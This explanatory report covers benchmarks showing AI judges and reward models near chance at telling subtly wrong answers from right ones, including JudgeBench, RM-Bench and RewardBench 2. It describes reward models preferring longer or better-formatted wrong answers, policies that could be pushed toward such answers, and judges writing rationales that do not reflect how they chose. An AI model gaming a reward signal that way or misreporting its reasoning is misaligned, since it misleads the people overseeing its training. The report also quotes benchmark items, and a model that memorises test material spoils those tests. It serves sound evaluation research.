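# Reward Models and AI Judges Near Chance on Expert-Hard Comparisons

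## What does it mean for an AI judge to be near chance?

An AI judge is an AI system that evaluates the answers of other AI systems. Developers use judges to compare models, to pick the best of several answers, and to provide the reward a model learns from. The judge is usually a large language model (LLM) or a model built on one, so it can make the same mistakes as the models it evaluates. In 2024, researchers tested judges on pairs of answers to hard questions, with one answer correct and the other subtly wrong. Several strong judges picked the correct answer only slightly more often than random guessing would.

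*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for judges, includes a pair of this kind. The question asks for the domain of tan(arccos(x²)), meaning all the values of x for which the function has a value. Both answers start from the facts that arccos(x²) exists only when x lies between −1 and 1 and that the tangent has no value at π/2. Any x that makes arccos(x²) equal to π/2 must therefore be excluded. One answer solves that equation, gets x = 0, and removes 0 from the interval. The other removes x² = 1 instead. Its longer version gives as a reason that arccos(1) = 0 and arccos(0) = π/2, but these true statements imply that x = 0 should be removed. The second answer's final interval excludes 1 but includes −1, although the two have the same square.

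OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both answers in the same tone and layout, and the judge has to say which is better. Anyone who remembers school trigonometry can tell by working through the problem, but someone who only skims the answers will find almost nothing to distinguish them.

### Reward models

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score. Developers train it on preference pairs: people, or sometimes another model, look at two answers to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. The usual design, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is a small neural network on top of the last layer of a pretrained language model. Write r(x, a) for the score of answer a to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired choices, turns two scores into the probability that the first answer wins:

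P(a beats b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))]

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under this formula, which depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

The model learns whatever features of the text predict the recorded choice. These may include correctness and length, but nothing in the procedure refers to truth. Liu and colleagues give an example using three explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence that named quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement", the wrong term, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.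 Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the correct answer a 50.2% chance of beating the short wrong answer and a 45.5% chance of beating the long one.

### LLM judges and generative reward models

An LLM judge needs no special training, only a prompt. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces several such prompts. The simplest shows the judge a question and two outputs and tells it to reply only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)". A more demanding one, from the Arena-Hard leaderboard, tells the judge to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it, and correct any mistakes. The judge then chooses one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one side through a tie to a clear win for the other.

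A judge can also grade one answer at a time, with or without a reference solution, but the results may not match those from comparing answers. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that an answer scored 5 may still lose to one scored 4 when the two are compared directly.

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict or score. This lets the model check individual steps that it would have to assess all at once if it gave only a score, and lets people inspect the reasoning. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains one such model. The model lists the differences between two answers and ignores the immaterial ones, such as length and decorative formatting. It turns the rest into criteria, applies each to both answers, and picks a winner.

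The design responds to a known weakness of training that rewards only the final verdict. A model trained this way can learn to choose by length or formatting, then write a plausible rationale that doesn't reflect how it chose.

The two kinds of judge overlap. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts general-purpose LLMs with a judging prompt and specially trained LLMs as two types of generative reward model. Models that output only a score form its third family.

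### Where the verdicts go

The first use is evaluation. Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, and open-ended questions have no answer key that a program could apply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed using strong LLMs in place of human voters.

Judges also choose among samples when a system generates many answers to one question and keeps the one that a judge or verifier rates highest. A verifier here is anything that marks a single answer correct or incorrect, such as a program, a test suite or a model. Generating more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but Tan and colleagues point out that a weak verifier then becomes the limit because it cannot find the correct answer.

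The third use is as the reward in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to human preferences, then train the policy, the model they want to improve, to produce answers the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the reward model the optimization target. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model of this type, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and about 31,000 to train the policy. Newer methods such as GRPO, which rewards each sampled answer relative to the average of its group, also need a reward signal.

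That signal is nearly always a stand-in for what the developers want. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) note in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that this is true even in mathematics and programming, where the rewards look objective. Automatic maths graders usually do not check the intermediate steps, and unit tests never cover everything a program might do.

### From marking answers to comparing them

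Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the judge prefers the correct one. Guessing gives 50%. Shang and colleagues call a version of this measure "ranking accuracy" and describe it as the primary metric for reward models. The measure is popular partly because it requires only a label for which answer is better, not a true reward for each answer.

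For a verifier that marks one answer at a time, four other quantities matter:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it accepts.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts, which equals 1 − TNR.
- Youden's index, J, is TPR − FPR. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a verifier whose marks carry no information has a J of 0.

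*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for J over plain accuracy because accuracy depends on the mix of answers in the test. In one of its cases, 8.3% of 1,000 answers broke a rule, so a judge that passed every answer would be right 91.7% of the time but have a J of 0.

To connect the two ways of measuring, suppose a verifier marks each answer in a pair separately, and a coin flip decides whenever both get the same mark. There are four possible outcomes, and the last column gives the figures for a verifier that accepts 55% of correct answers and 45% of incorrect ones.

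| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Result | Probability | TPR 0.55, FPR 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepted | rejected | right choice | TPR × (1 − FPR) | 0.3025 |
| accepted | accepted | coin toss | TPR × FPR | 0.2475 |
| rejected | rejected | coin toss | (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR) | 0.2475 |
| rejected | accepted | wrong choice | (1 − TPR) × FPR | 0.2025 |

Pairwise accuracy is the first row plus half of the two middle rows:

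TPR × (1 − FPR) + ½ × [TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR)]

The products cancel, leaving ½ + ½ × (TPR − FPR), or (1 + J)/2. In the worked case, J is 0.1 and the pairwise accuracy is 0.3025 + 0.2475 = 0.55. This verifier gives both answers the same mark in almost half of all pairs. When it marks them differently, it gets the order wrong about two times in five.

The formula can also be read as describing a judge that either detects the decisive error or guesses. If it detects the error in a share k of the pairs, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2. On this reading, a judge with 85% accuracy can tell the answers apart in 70% of pairs, and one with 55% accuracy can do so in only 10%.

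J also determines how much of a real difference between two models an evaluation shows. If a share p of a model's answers are correct, the verifier accepts a share TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) of all its answers. Collot and colleagues use this to show that the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by J. With a J of 0.1, a model that is 20 points better than another scores only 2 points higher.

The formula has limits. Pairwise accuracy does not show whether a verifier is lenient or strict. A verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.85 also has a J of 0.1 and scores 55%, but it accepts nearly everything. An LLM judge that reads both answers together can compare them directly, unlike a verifier that sees one answer at a time. A reward model becomes an accept-or-reject verifier only once someone picks a threshold. Because it rarely gives two answers identical scores, its raw scores may still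 rank two answers that fall on the same side of that threshold.

### What makes a problem expert-hard

In this report, a problem is expert-hard when only a specialist can tell a right answer from a wrong one and crowd workers' preferences do not track correctness. Tan and colleagues give an example from a set of college-level exam questions: "Which muscle is most active when the lower jaw moves to the right?" The correct answer is the left lateral pterygoid, which pulls the left side of the jaw forward, swinging the jaw to the right. An equally confident explanation of why it was the right lateral pterygoid would persuade most people who had never studied anatomy.

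Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should check first whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then whether people would like its style. Crowd workers can judge instruction-following and style. But when they have limited time to check a difficult proof or a long piece of code, they may choose whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. Their votes then reflect style, even though the test is meant to measure correctness.

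This is largely why a judge can agree with people on ordinary chat and still do badly on expert-hard pairs. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models to 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, GPT-4's agreement fell to 66%. Agreement also depended heavily on which models wrote the answers, from about 70% for models of similar quality to close to 100% for models far apart. Many of the pairs were easy because the six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model with no training as an assistant.

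Agreement also doesn't measure correctness. If a judge and a crowd both prefer long, tidy answers, they will agree whether or not those answers are right. In the same study, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions with the default prompt, and it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Ten questions are too few to estimate a reliable failure rate, but they show that the judge that closely matched human preferences could still miss plain errors.

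Expert-hard test pairs remove easy cues. In JudgeBench, one model wrote both answers in every pair, and the correct and incorrect answers average 562 and 561 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A judge gains nothing there by preferring longer answers or recognizing a stronger model's style, so it has to guess if it cannot find the error.

Whether a judge is near chance depends on the pairs it is given. Chen and colleagues list GPT-4o at 96.1% on the ordinary chat pairs of RewardBench, an older test of reward models, and at 72.5% on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, the same model did little better than guessing. Newer judges also score higher. On 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions, Huang and colleagues measured 74.6% for GPT-4o and 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the models they tested in 2026.

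## Which tests found judges near chance, and what were the scores?

Most of the near-chance scores come from three test sets released in October 2024: JudgeBench, the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, and RM-Bench. Others come from a 2024 study of judges on mathematics and from RewardBench 2, a 2025 test set. The tests differ in where the wrong answers come from and in what besides correctness distinguishes them from right answers, and both differences greatly affect the scores.

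### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

JudgeBench starts from a simple idea. If a model gets a hard question right on some attempts and wrong on others, it will probably also struggle to tell those attempts apart. Tan and colleagues turned this into a procedure that works on any set of questions with checkable answers:

1. Sample several answers to each question from one strong model, in this case GPT-4o.
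2. Grade every answer against the known solution.
3. Discard questions that the model always got right or always got wrong.
4. From each remaining question, pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.
5. Show each pair to the judge twice, swapping the order, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong.

The knowledge pairs come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of 12,032 college-level exam questions in 14 disciplines with up to ten options each. The reasoning pairs use logic puzzles from LiveBench, and the mathematics pairs use competition problems from the same source. LiveBench releases new questions every month so that models can't have trained on them. The coding pairs use programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

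Tan and colleagues drew 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, 100 per discipline, but GPT-4o produced both right and wrong answers to only 347 of them. They then took 11 pairs from each discipline. The finished set has 350 pairs, with 154 in knowledge, 98 in reasoning, 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding.

The automatic checkers sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because of its format. A judge could then have picked the answer labeled correct just by spotting the other's odd format. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini extract and grade each final answer regardless of format, and they dropped every answer on which the two methods disagreed.

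Judges tend to favour their own writing, and taking both answers from one generator also keeps this bias from raising or lowering their scores. However, the pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o itself.

### The JudgeBench scores

The table gives the percentage of pairs that selected judges got right. GPT-4o appears twice, once with a bare prompt and once with the Arena-Hard prompt, which has the judge answer the question first.

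| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, bare prompt | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Arena-Hard prompt | 55.8 | 54.1 | 69.6 | 50.0 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Arena-Hard prompt | 49.4 | 42.9 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 47.1 |
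| PandaLM (fine-tuned judge) | 9.1 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 16.7 | 13.1 |
| Skywork critic 70B (fine-tuned judge) | 55.8 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B (reward model) | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 54.8 | 59.4 |

GPT-4o with the bare prompt got 178 of the 350 pairs right, or 50.9%. Random guessing would score between about 45% and 55% on this test 95% of the time, so 50.9% looks like guessing and 56.6% is only a little better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model in the 2024 comparison, scored clearly above that range but still failed on more than a third of the pairs.

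An LLM judge that guesses separately for each order of the two answers will often give conflicting verdicts and score below 50%, so GPT-4o's score of 50.9% does not show that its verdicts were no better than guesses.

The category scores are less certain than the totals. With only 42 coding pairs, random guessing could score from about 36% to 64%, a range that includes every coding score in the table except those of Gemini 1.5 Pro and PandaLM. The knowledge result is more certain because Tan and colleagues repeated the test with 770 pairs. GPT-4o fell from 50.7% to 46.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 62.3% to 63.3%, and the ranking of the six judges they retested stayed the same.

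Judges fine-tuned to compare answers scored between 13.1% and 57.4%. Most scored well under 50%, but they did not usually prefer the wrong answer. PandaLM declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts, and a tie in both orders counts as a failure. JudgeLM-7B gave contradictory verdicts on 60% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Both models could read only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues often had to cut off the beginnings of the answers. One version of another judge, Prometheus 2, sometimes gave verdicts such as "10/10" that named neither answer. The two Skywork critics avoided most of these failures and scored 53.4% and 57.4%, close to GPT-4o's score. The other judges' low scores therefore reflect unreliable output more than an inability to find errors.

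The five reward models did better, scoring 59.4% to 64.3%. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.3%, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 40.9% as an LLM judge. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that a small specialized reward model can judge a stronger model's answers. But some of the gap arises because a reward model scores each answer separately, so changing the order of the answers cannot change its verdict.

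Older tests had produced much higher scores. RewardBench has two reasoning sets that resemble JudgeBench's mathematics and coding pairs. One contrasts correct and incorrect mathematical solutions, and the other contrasts working and buggy code. The strongest model scored 97% on these sets, while the top reward models scored only 64% on JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues suspect that contamination partly explains the 97%, because many developers train reward models on the data behind the mathematics set. The gap therefore can't be attributed to difficulty alone.

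### The same question with thousands of pairs

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a set of tests meant to predict how useful a reward model would be in training without a full training run. One part uses human votes, and another uses answers that can be checked for correctness. The correctness part has the same basic design as JudgeBench, but it has far more pairs of answers, generated by more models.

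The questions come from five sets: MMLU-Pro, the competition problems of MATH, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the short programming tasks of MBPP-Plus, and IFEval, which tests whether an answer obeys explicit instructions. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini each answered up to 500 questions per set, 32 times per question. Frick and colleagues then removed questions that were too easy or too hard for the model answering them. In most sets, these were questions the model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. That left 2,555 groups of 32 answers, and from each group they drew five pairs with one right and one wrong answer.

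Each judge saw each pair once, with the two answers in random order, so guessing gives 50%. The table gives the range of accuracies, in per cent, for nine reward models and for three LLM judges (Claude 3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B) under two prompts. The last column shows the accuracy of a baseline that nearly always prefers the longer answer.

| Questions | Reward models | LLM judges, AlpacaEval prompt | LLM judges, Arena-Hard prompt | Longer answer |
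|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 54–77 | 57–66 | 71–81 | 48 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 63–79 | 63–66 | 73–86 | 50 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 53–59 | 53–56 | 56–63 | 48 |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 44–74 | 52 | 54–58 | 31 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 54–64 | 56–57 | 56–58 | 52 |

GPQA, which uses graduate-level questions, gives the clearest near-chance result for reward models. The best of them, Athene-RM-70B, scored 59% on GPQA and 77% on the college-level questions of MMLU-Pro. If a judge either finds the decisive error or guesses, it found the error in 18% of the GPQA pairs and 54% of the MMLU-Pro pairs. The other eight reward models ranged from 54% to 70% on MMLU-Pro but only from 53% to 57% on GPQA.

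Some of the judges' errors on GPQA may be due to lucky guesses by the generator. On a multiple-choice question, a generator can reason badly and still choose the right option. A judge that prefers a well-argued wrong answer to this badly argued right one is then marked wrong. Frick and colleagues removed questions with very few correct answers partly for this reason, but made exceptions for sets with few valid options.

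With the Arena-Hard prompt, Claude 3.5's score rose from 63% to 86% on MATH and from 66% to 81% on MMLU-Pro, but only from 52% to 54% on MBPP-Plus. The prompt has the judge write its own answer first, which seems to have helped most where the judge could compare final answers.

The scores in the code column need careful reading because length was a strong clue on MBPP-Plus. The baseline that favours longer answers scored 31%, so the wrong program was usually longer, and always choosing the shorter one would have scored roughly 69%. Only one reward model, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, did better, at 74%. But Liu and colleagues measured just 53.2% for it on RM-Bench's coding pairs, where right and wrong answers in the same style are nearly equal in length. Much of its lead on MBPP-Plus may therefore have come from a preference for short programs.

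Frick and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of up to 32 answers. On MBPP-Plus, many of the models eventually chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew. A larger set is more likely to contain a wrong program that the reward model overrates.

### When the wrong answer looks better

JudgeBench and Preference Proxy Evaluations take the two answers in each pair from the same model. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) mostly compares answers from different models. It uses eight open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, both to solve mathematics problems and to judge each other's solutions. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) and MATH.

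The judge had to say whether both answers were correct, neither was, only the first was, or only the second was. Guessing evenly among these four verdicts gives 25%, so the scores are not comparable with JudgeBench's. When exactly one answer was correct, the strongest judges did fairly well. Llama 3.1 70B scored 78% on GSM8K, 66% on AQUA-RAT and 72% on MATH, and Qwen 2.5 14B scored 77%, 69% and 80%. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, scored between 23% and 28%, close to chance.

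A judge could average around 70% and still regularly choose the stronger model's wrong answers. In some cases, judges were almost always right when the stronger of the two models had answered correctly, but their accuracy was often below 20% when the weaker model was correct. Judge accuracy correlated strongly with the difference in ability between the two models (r² above 0.78).

Stephan and colleagues suspected that judges respond partly to how a strong model writes. They trained simple classifiers on word choice or sequences of parts of speech, and these correctly predicted about 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts. This fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it, since a solution's wording can also indicate whether it is correct.

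The same bias can be harmless or even useful for ranking models, because favouring the better model's answers leads to the right overall ranking. All the large judges correctly identified the better model in every comparison. They were far less useful for picking individual answers. On average, the answers Llama 3.1 70B selected were only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the better candidate's own answers, and those Qwen 2.5 14B selected were 0.9 points more accurate. For every judge tested this way, having it solve the problem itself and taking a majority vote of the three answers worked at least as well on average.

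RM-Bench tests the effect of style directly. Liu and colleagues rewrote each right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. They compared every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average score of the nearly 40 reward models tested, scored 89.0% when the right answer had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

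That last figure is close to 50% because the model did much better on safety questions, which raised the average. In mathematics and coding it scored only 28.4% and 30.7% on those pairs, choosing the wrong answer about seven times in ten, so it was not guessing. A policy trained on such judgments would be consistently pushed towards longer and more heavily formatted answers, including wrong ones.

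### One right answer among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) came out after reward models had become very good at the original RewardBench. Most of its questions have one correct answer and three incorrect ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. About 70% of the prompts were previously unpublished requests from real users. Reward models that led on the old test scored at least 20 points lower on the new one.

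The set has 1,865 prompts in six domains. A sixth of the final score comes from a domain called Ties, where several answers are equally good and a model should rank all of them above the bad ones. For each of the other five, the table shows how the wrong answers were produced and the range of scores among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list. The last column converts these scores to the scale of the pairwise tests, assuming that a model either recognizes the right answer or guesses among all four.

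| Domain | Origin of the answers | Score (%) | Pairwise equivalent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | ordinary attempts | 35–66 | 57–78 |
| Mathematics | ordinary attempts | 62–90 | 74–93 |
| Factuality | ordinary attempts and deliberate errors | 67–87 | 78–91 |
| Safety | ordinary attempts and prompted answers | 88–97 | 92–98 |
| Focus | answers to an altered question | 81–98 | 87–99 |

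The precise instructions domain adds a requirement such as "Answer without the letter u" to a request, and a program checks whether each answer complies. In the Focus domain, the wrong answers come from a model that was given a slightly changed version of the question, so they miss the point of the original. The leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 98.4% on Focus but 66.3% on precise instructions.

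Models thus did worst where a generator had made the errors by itself, and best where the test's designers had induced them. This suggests that natural errors are harder to catch, but the domains also require different skills, so error type may not explain the whole difference. The Factuality domain mixes natural and induced errors, but Malik and colleagues do not report separate scores for each.

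Factuality may also be easier than it looks, because the answers it counts as wrong are ones that two language models had already labelled wrong. Malik and colleagues had the two models label each answer and kept it only if the labels agreed. An answer with an error that only one model caught was dropped, and one with an error that both missed could be kept as correct.

### Where the tests agree

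One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was tested on all four sets, so we can use its scores to compare domains without changing the judge. The RM-Bench figures are averages over all combinations of styles, and the RewardBench 2 figures are for choosing one answer from four.

| Domain | JudgeBench | Preference Proxy Evaluations | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
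| Knowledge and facts | 59.1 | 64 (MMLU-Pro), 57 (GPQA) | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 70 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| Code | 50.0 | 52 | 54.5 | not tested |
| Safety | not tested | not tested | 95.7 | 93.3 |

Judges scored closest to chance on code in every test that included it. Four of the five reward models on JudgeBench scored 50.0% on the coding pairs, and the three LLM judges in Preference Proxy Evaluations scored between 52% and 58%. A program can fail because of one line or one unusual input, and these judges had to find the fault without running the code.

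Mathematics was easier, at least when the two answers had similar styles. With both prompts, GPT-4o did better on JudgeBench's mathematics pairs than on any other category. The advantage largely disappeared on RM-Bench when the wrong answer was presented more attractively, with a score of 28.4%.

Reward models did worse on knowledge questions that required more expertise. They detected many of the factual errors in RM-Bench's general chat questions and fewer of those in college-level questions, and they were only slightly better than guessing on GPQA. Safety pairs were easiest, probably because one answer visibly refuses the request and the other complies. Liu and colleagues plotted the correctness scores of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a very large reward model from Nvidia. Right and wrong answers formed separate groups only for safety and overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

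Newer judges have scored higher than those tested in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 80.9% on the same 350 JudgeBench pairs in Tan and colleagues' updated results. In 2026, Chen and colleagues reached an average of 76.1% on RM-Bench with a generative reward model of 8 billion parameters, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model of 2024. Scores improved less on code than on mathematics. The best model in their comparison reached 86.4% on the mathematics pairs, but no model exceeded 66.6% on the coding pairs.

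## How much of the near-chance result comes from how it was measured?

GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench, about what guessing would produce. A judge's score depends not only on whether it can find the error, but also on the scoring rule, the number of pairs, how the designers chose them, mistakes in the answer key and the form of the reply. Several of these lowered the 2024 scores. A rough correction for two of them suggests that GPT-4o did better than guessing but still poorly, finding the decisive error in about a quarter of the pairs, while the published score implies about 2%.

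### What a guess scores when the answers swap places

On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts and double ties as wrong. A judge that picks the correct answer once and calls a tie once is still scored as correct. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes scoring in both orders as standard practice and uses a stricter version that requires the right choice both times.

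Tan and colleagues compare the resulting scores with a random baseline of 50%. Yet a judge that flips a fresh coin at each showing must win twice, so it scores only ½ × ½ = 25%. To reach 50%, a guessing judge has to stick to its guess, for instance by always choosing the answer with more equations. Tan and colleagues do not work out these baselines, but they follow from the rule:

| Judge | Score in two orders | Average score in one order |
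|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 0% | 50% |
| Flips a fresh coin each time | 25% | 50% |
| Guesses once and sticks to it | 50% | 50% |
| Follows content in 70% of pairs, position in 30% | 56% | 71% |

The judge in the last row follows content on 70% of pairs and is right on 80% of those, which gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. On the other 30%, its two verdicts contradict each other, so exactly one is right. A test that showed each pair once would count half of these pairs as correct, adding 15 points for a total of 71%. On JudgeBench this judge would look barely better than a coin flip, but someone who asked it twice and ignored contradictory verdicts would get an answer on 70% of pairs, and 80% of those answers would be right.

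Ties also change the baseline. Under JudgeBench's rule, a judge that guesses independently in each order and calls a tie with probability t has an expected score of (1 − t)(1 + 3t)/4. This score peaks at one third, when wins, ties and losses are equally likely. *mimeo* (2026) similarly warns that the consistency between the two orders expected by chance depends on how often the judge uses each verdict.

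When a judge never calls a tie, its single-order accuracy equals its two-order score plus half the share of pairs on which it contradicts itself. Tan and colleagues report the two-order score and the share of contradictory pairs for the Skywork critics, which never called a tie. The 70B critic scored 57.4% and contradicted itself on 18.3% of pairs, so its single-order accuracy was 66.6%. The 8B critic had a two-order score of 53.4% and a single-order accuracy of 62.9%.

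This changes the comparison with reward models, whose verdicts don't depend on the order of the responses and whose chance level is 50%. Skywork's 8B reward model scored 62.3%, nine points above the critic of the same size. The two are level when measured in a single order, so the whole gap comes from the scoring rule.

GPT-4o's bare prompt didn't allow ties either. Its single-order accuracy could be anywhere from 50.9% to 75.4%, depending on how many of its misses were contradictions. If its verdicts were contradictory about as often as the Skywork critics' were, that accuracy would be about 60%.

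Two-order scoring cannot explain all the near-chance results, though, because some tests did not use it. Preference Proxy Evaluations showed each pair once, and judges still scored between 52% and 58% on code. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) averaged scores across the two orders for 5,352 pairs of programs, repairs and unit tests, which also puts chance at 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 54.8%.

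### Why verdicts change

A judge may contradict itself because it prefers a position or because its output varies between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured the second effect by rerunning identical comparisons on 29 tasks. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini changed their verdicts about 14% of the time on average. Most of the changes came from a minority of tasks, with median rates of 4% and 6% and maximums of 46% and 56%. Tan and colleagues removed most of this variation on JudgeBench by having each judge always choose the most likely next token, so the contradictions there come mainly from swapping the order of the answers.

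In CodeJudgeBench, swapping the order of the two answers changed a judge's accuracy by as much as 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on all three tasks when the correct answer came second. Qwen3-32B did better with the correct answer first when judging newly written code, but second when judging repairs, so no fixed correction for position would work for both models.

The strongest judges now show little position bias on questions with a right answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities. On JudgeBench, JEV was 6.4 points more accurate when the correct answer came second, while GPT-6 Astra's accuracy varied by less than a point.

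The order in which models see two options still affects their preferences when quality is a matter of degree. In *CodeHOI* (2026), four recent models compared computer-generated scenes of hands handling objects, and swapping the order reversed between 11.7% and 20.0% of their preferences, though such close comparisons may have no right answer.

A judge that has found a decisive error has no reason to change its verdict when the order of the answers is swapped, so contradictory verdicts do indicate an inability to judge the pair. But they are a milder failure than choosing the wrong answer both times, and JudgeBench's headline score treats the two the same.

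### How many pairs are enough?

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50%, that is 2.7 points for JudgeBench's 350 pairs and 7.7 points for its 42 coding pairs.

With only 42 coding pairs, a useful judge could still score near chance. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), 42 pairs can reliably distinguish a judge from chance only if its true accuracy is about 71% or more. Telling 55% from 50% would take about 780 pairs. Four of the five reward models got exactly 21 of the 42 coding pairs right, but that score doesn't rule out a true accuracy of 60%.

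The five similar scores are not independent confirmations of the near-chance result, because all the judges saw the same 42 pairs. If those pairs happened to be unusually hard, that would have lowered every score.

Larger tests make bad luck an unlikely explanation for the overall result. Preference Proxy Evaluations has about 2,555 pairs per question set on average. The standard error would be one point if the pairs were independent, but they aren't, because five come from each group of answers. If each group provided only as much information as a single pair, the error would be about 2.2 points. With that error, a reward model scoring 57% on GPQA is probably above chance, but one scoring 53% may not be. In CodeJudgeBench, the standard error of a judge's average is below one point, so even Gemini 2.0 Flash's 54.8% reflects a small amount of ability.

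The choice of baseline matters more here than the sample size. GPT-4o's score of 50.9% is a third of a standard error above the expected score of a judge that guesses at random once and keeps that guess, but about eleven standard errors above that of a judge that guesses again each time.

### Pairs chosen because a model was inconsistent

To measure how much harder JudgeBench is for GPT-4o, which wrote the answers, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models then judged both sets with the Arena-Hard prompt:

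| Judge | Pairs written by GPT-4o | Pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude led GPT-4o by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's pairs and trailed it by 9.1 on its own, a swing of 16.8 points. If judging its own pairs lowers each model's score by the same amount, that amount is half the swing, or about 8 points. Tan and colleagues do not make this calculation, and the estimate is rough because each score has a standard error of around 3 points and Claude's pairs include a larger share of knowledge questions, which are among the hardest. Still, the most quoted near-chance score comes from a model judging its own pairs, which were built to be hard for that model.

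Other judges did not have this disadvantage, but Llama 3.1 405B did only about as well as GPT-4o on GPT-4o's pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

Because of this selection, JudgeBench also does not measure how well a judge would do on an average exam question. The first set excludes about three quarters of the sampled MMLU-Pro questions, and Claude's set excludes even more, keeping only 233 of 1,400.

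JudgeBench includes only questions that the generator answered both correctly and incorrectly, which suits some uses. When a system picks among several answers from one model, the judge's choice affects correctness only if some answers are right and others wrong. But a verifier that marks single answers must also reject answers to questions that the generator always gets wrong, and JudgeBench contains no such questions.

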